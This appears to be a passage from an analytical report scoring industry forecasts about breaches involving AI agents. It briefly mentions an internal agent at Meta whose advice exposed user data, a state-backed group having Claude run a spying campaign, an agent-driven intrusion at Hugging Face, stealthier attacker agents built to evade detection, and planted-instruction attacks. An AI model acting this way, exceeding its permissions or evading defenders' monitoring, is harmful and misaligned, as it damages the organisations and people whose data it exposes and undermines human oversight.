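News reports can also blur the difference between attacks and breaches caused by a company's own agents. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, predicted a breach caused by a company's own agents, but the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) called it an "Agentic AI-Powered Breach", which sounds like an attack. The article itself draws the distinction properly. It then turns to attackers, reporting a claim by the security company Check Point that a tool called Hexstrike-AI had cut some hacking tasks from days or weeks to under ten minutes.

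### Four forecasts

Four forecasts have had enough publicity, or come from a good enough source, to be worth scoring. The earliest is from Gartner (2024), which sells research and advice to companies' IT departments. The next is in *Predictions 2026* from Forrester, a competitor of Gartner. The third is in the *2026 Data Breach Industry Forecast* from Experian, a credit-reporting company that also helps organisations respond to breaches. The fourth is a short statement in the executive summary of Verizon's 2026 DBIR.

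| Source | Published | Forecast | Agents covered | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | October 2024 | Agent abuse behind a quarter of enterprise breaches by 2028 | Deployed and attacker-run | Undercut for deployed agents, undecidable for attacker-run agents |
| Forrester | October 2025 | A public breach caused by an agent deployment, with dismissals, in 2026 | Deployed | Partly supported, but no known dismissals |
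| Experian | December 2025 | Agents may overtake human error as the leading cause | Mostly attacker-run | Undecidable as worded, undercut on Experian's own definition of error |
| Verizon | May 2026 | "Refinement, not revolution" | Mostly attacker-run | Supported for the types of attack, undecided for their number |

None of the four names a dataset that could settle it. The standings therefore depend on which reading of the words seems fairest.

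### A quarter of breaches by 2028

Gartner released ten predictions at its own conference on 22 October 2024. One was that by 2028 "25% of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI agent abuse", by both outsiders and malicious insiders. Gartner reasoned that companies already could not see many of the places where intruders could attack them, and that agents would add many more. It also expected outsiders and disgruntled employees to create their own agents. The forecast therefore covers more than breaches that come through a company's own agents.

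Some retellings are even broader. Intelligent CXO's *a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) quotes Gartner's forecast correctly in its text but leaves agents out of the headline. IBM's one in four does not count under Gartner's wording, because most of the attacks behind it used deepfakes or malware, but someone who remembered only the headline could take it as proof that Gartner had been right two years early.

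"By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The forecast would be checked against the 2028 edition of the DBIR under the first reading and the 2029 edition under the second. Neither edition would settle the question unless Verizon began to record whether AI agents were involved in breaches. "Enterprise" may also exclude small organisations, which supply a large part of Verizon's data.

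Gartner's forecast counts only breaches that are "traced back" to agents. Victims' logs rarely show whether an attacker used an agent, so agents could help with a quarter of all breaches while investigators traced only a few per cent to them. The forecast would then be wrong as worded, even though agents had contributed to as many breaches as Gartner predicted.

For deployed agents, the evidence points against the forecast. The confirmed thefts through companies' agents, or through software those agents relied on, come from only a handful of campaigns, and in the largest the intruder simply used stolen tokens. For agents to account for a quarter of breaches, there would have to be about 33 new agent breaches for every 100 breaches that happen today. That is not impossible, since one widely used agent product could expose thousands of customers, but the incidents so far don't suggest growth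 on that scale.

The part of Gartner's forecast about attackers' agents looks more plausible than it did in spring 2026, because the autumn's attacks show that criminals can adopt free agent frameworks within months. Gartner also deserves credit for expecting attackers to build agents at a time when few companies had any experience with them. Less than a year later, a state-backed group had Claude run most of a spying campaign. But no breach dataset measures the share of breaches that involve attackers' agents, so there is no figure to compare with Gartner's forecast of a quarter.

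Gartner has a commercial interest in the subject. Another of its ten predictions was that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand "Guardian Agents", software that supervises other agents. A client worried by the breach forecast would naturally want advice about such software.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Gartner also predicted in March 2025 that by March 2027 agents would halve the time attackers need to take over exposed accounts. The forecast covers only attackers' agents. Checking it requires a baseline for the takeover time, which the article doesn't give. Mandiant's figures for how fast one criminal group hands access to another can't serve as the baseline, because that interval fell for reasons unrelated to AI.

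### A public breach and dismissals

Forrester predicted that in 2026 an agent deployment "will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2 October 2025) reported this as a prediction of the "first" such breach, but that word is not in Forrester's public summary, which mentions that generative AI had already caused several breaches.

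Forrester's reasoning was about accidents. It argued that agents without proper limits may put speed ahead of accuracy, especially when they deal directly with customers. It also expected companies to unfairly blame individual employees for breaches caused by a series of failures. The Drift and LiteLLM thefts don't count towards the forecast because outsiders deliberately stole keys and data in both.

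The best candidate is an incident at Meta in March 2026. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The engineer followed the agent's flawed advice, which exposed sensitive user data to employees without permission to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). OECD calls the agent "rogue", while ITPro puts more weight on the engineer's decision to trust the advice.

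The case meets some of Forrester's conditions, since a company's own agent was involved and the incident became public through the press. It is debatable whether the agent caused the incident, because a person made the change. Kumar and colleagues classify such events separately, as cases where a human acted on an AI system's output. It is also unclear whether the incident was a breach, because the ability to open a file doesn't prove that anyone did.

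There seem to have been no reports that Meta dismissed anyone. The dismissals are the demanding part of the forecast. Once thousands of companies run agents, a public breach somewhere is almost certain. The chance that at least one leads to a publicly known dismissal is

1 − (1 − d)^n

where n is the number of public breaches that agents cause in the year and d is the chance that any one of them leads to such a dismissal. If d were 5%, five breaches would give a 23% chance and 20 breaches a 64% chance. These values are illustrative, but they suggest that Forrester's forecast depended on there being many public cases, or on companies being quick to blame their staff.

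Only a few weeks of 2026 remain, but companies rarely announce dismissals, and one from 2026 might come to light in a court case a year or two later. A fair scorer would mark the forecast as wrong at the end of the year and revise the mark if such evidence appeared.

Forrester used the forecast to recommend AEGIS, its own framework for securing agents, and invited readers to book a session with its advisers. The forecast's account of how things go wrong is still fairly accurate. The registry's 34 harmful events that involved no attacker are the kind of failure it described, though many were not breaches.

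### Agents and human error

Experian predicted that the use of AI agents for fraud and cybercrime "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches". The full report describes hackers slipping their own agents into a company's network of agents to disrupt it or steal from it, but none of the known thefts worked this way.

Experian's summaries of the forecast are stronger than the forecast itself. The report's executive summary refers to "AI overtaking human error", without "may" or "agents", as does the web page that presents the report. The original wording can never be wrong, because something that "may" happen in 2026 or beyond may also not happen. The summary wording could in principle be tested, but the answer depends on what counts as AI and what counts as error.

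Experian attributes 68% to 95% of breaches to human error, in which it includes phishing, other social engineering and insider threats. The 68% matches Verizon's original 2024 figure for the human element. The comparable figure in Verizon's 2026 edition is 62%, up slightly from 60%. A narrower definition would count only mistakes such as misdirected emails, which Verizon puts at 8%.

| Meaning of "human error" | Compared with all AI-enabled attacks (25% in IBM's study) | Compared with breaches through deployed agents (probably a few per cent at most) |
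|---|---|---|
| Human element in general, 62% | Error well ahead | Error far ahead |
| Mistakes only, 8% | AI ahead | Error probably ahead |

The percentages come from different samples and don't share a base, so the table gives only the likely order. Only one combination supports Experian's forecast, and it already did so before Experian made the forecast. In that combination, AI-enabled attacks made up 16% of breaches in IBM's 2025 study, and mistakes made up 12% in Verizon's 2025 edition. By Experian's own definition of error, AI is far behind.

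The broad definition has a further problem. Experian supports its forecast with IBM's 2025 findings, in which 37% of AI-enabled attacks used phishing messages written by AI and 35% used deepfakes. Both methods work by fooling a person, so each successful attack counts under both AI and human error. More attacks of this kind could raise AI's share for years without AI overtaking human error.

Experian also uses its evidence loosely. It writes that 97% of IBM's respondents had an AI-related security incident and lacked proper access controls. That is hard to believe, because IBM found a year later that just over 20% had experienced a breach targeting AI. The 97% is more likely the share that lacked proper access controls among organisations that had such an incident.

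Its scoring of its own past forecasts is no stricter. A year earlier, Experian had predicted that internal fraud would rise, and it now cites a survey in which 61% of US companies had suffered insider breaches within two years. That is a level, and a rise needs two measurements. To support a prediction that more teenagers would take up hacking, it cites a figure on how many had experienced cyberbullying, which is a different thing. (It also mentions an FBI notice and a finding that children carried out 57% of school breaches, which are more relevant.)

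Experian, which sells breach notification and response services, describes its forecast as a look into a "crystal ball" that nobody should treat as formal advice. The forecast can mislead people who see its headline repeated without that disclaimer.

### Refinement, not revolution

Verizon's phrase comes from a note on the cover design of its executive summary, published in May 2026. In the note, Verizon concedes that attacks may be becoming faster and more numerous, but says that defenders have long faced these challenges and that the change "does not necessitate an upheaval". As a forecast, this implies that agents will mostly increase the use of existing routes into organisations and that existing defences will remain the right ones.

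Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's records that AI has mainly helped attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The report adds that this judgement "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published", and much stronger models did arrive before it came out.

Evidence since the forecasts were published has mostly supported their predictions about the kinds of attack. The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, and the thefts linked to companies' own agents relied on stolen tokens and tampered software. The intrusion at Hugging Face is a partial exception. The agent used an old method, exploiting software flaws, but nobody had decided to attack the company, so defenders looking for suspects with a motive would have found none.

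The phrase may or may not fit the number of attacks. A hospital that must install urgent fixes within hours instead of weeks may need new staff, new suppliers and a different way of testing updates. Its managers could reasonably call that an upheaval even if every intruder used a familiar technique. Verizon's figures on patching, which got worse in 2025, suggest that many organisations cannot simply do the same things faster.

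A fairer test could count the forecast as wrong if the 2028 edition lists a new first step specific to AI agents with at least 5% of breaches. The 5% threshold is this report's suggestion. The least common first step in the 2026 edition's list, pretexting, had 6%, so a new one of about that size would matter to anyone planning defences. The test would miss a large rise in attacks that use existing first steps, which would need a separate test based on counts.

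Verizon's analysts suggest watching whether more of the malicious users that AI companies detect become high-risk, and whether these users seek help with a wider range of techniques or with rarer ones. Anthropic has published a longer analysis that covers 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, while Verizon's version covers 793 users. Anyone tracking changes would need to use comparable samples.

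Verizon sells security services and gains attention from its report, but telling customers that they mostly need the defences they already know is not an obvious sales pitch. Verizon was less restrained in its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced the report. The release describes AI as "accelerating attacks from months to hours" and states that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. In the report, the 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, whether or not their employer has approved it.

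### Forecasts from governments and researchers

Government agencies have less to gain from alarming potential customers, although they do compete for budgets. In early November 2026, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks over the coming months. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is early support for the forecast, but it comes from the agency that made the forecast, and part of the rise happened before the warning. A better test would be to compare the number of serious incidents in the NCSC's next annual review with the previous year's, using the same definition. Even if the number clearly increased, the mix of breaches could stay the same.

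The NCSC also expects attackers' agents to become harder to detect if developers design them for stealth. Defenders could test this by running the same decoy systems for a year and checking whether they detect a falling proportion of the agents that get in. Stealthier agents would also affect the other forecasts, because investigators would have even less to trace.

Academic work has mostly avoided dated predictions about breaches. Murray and colleagues did not predict a share of breaches for any year, so their estimates can't be scored against outcomes. Pustozerova and colleagues come closer to a forecast, describing elaborate attacks on AI models as rare but worth preparing for because they could do great harm. A forecaster could make this checkable by predicting that fewer than, say, 2% of breaches in a given DBIR edition will begin with planted instructions.

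Jungco (2026), in *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027*, collects experts' warnings on subjects from rogue agents to gaps in cyber insurance. A prediction about insurance may be the easiest to check, because insurers state in writing whether a policy covers harm done by a company's agent.
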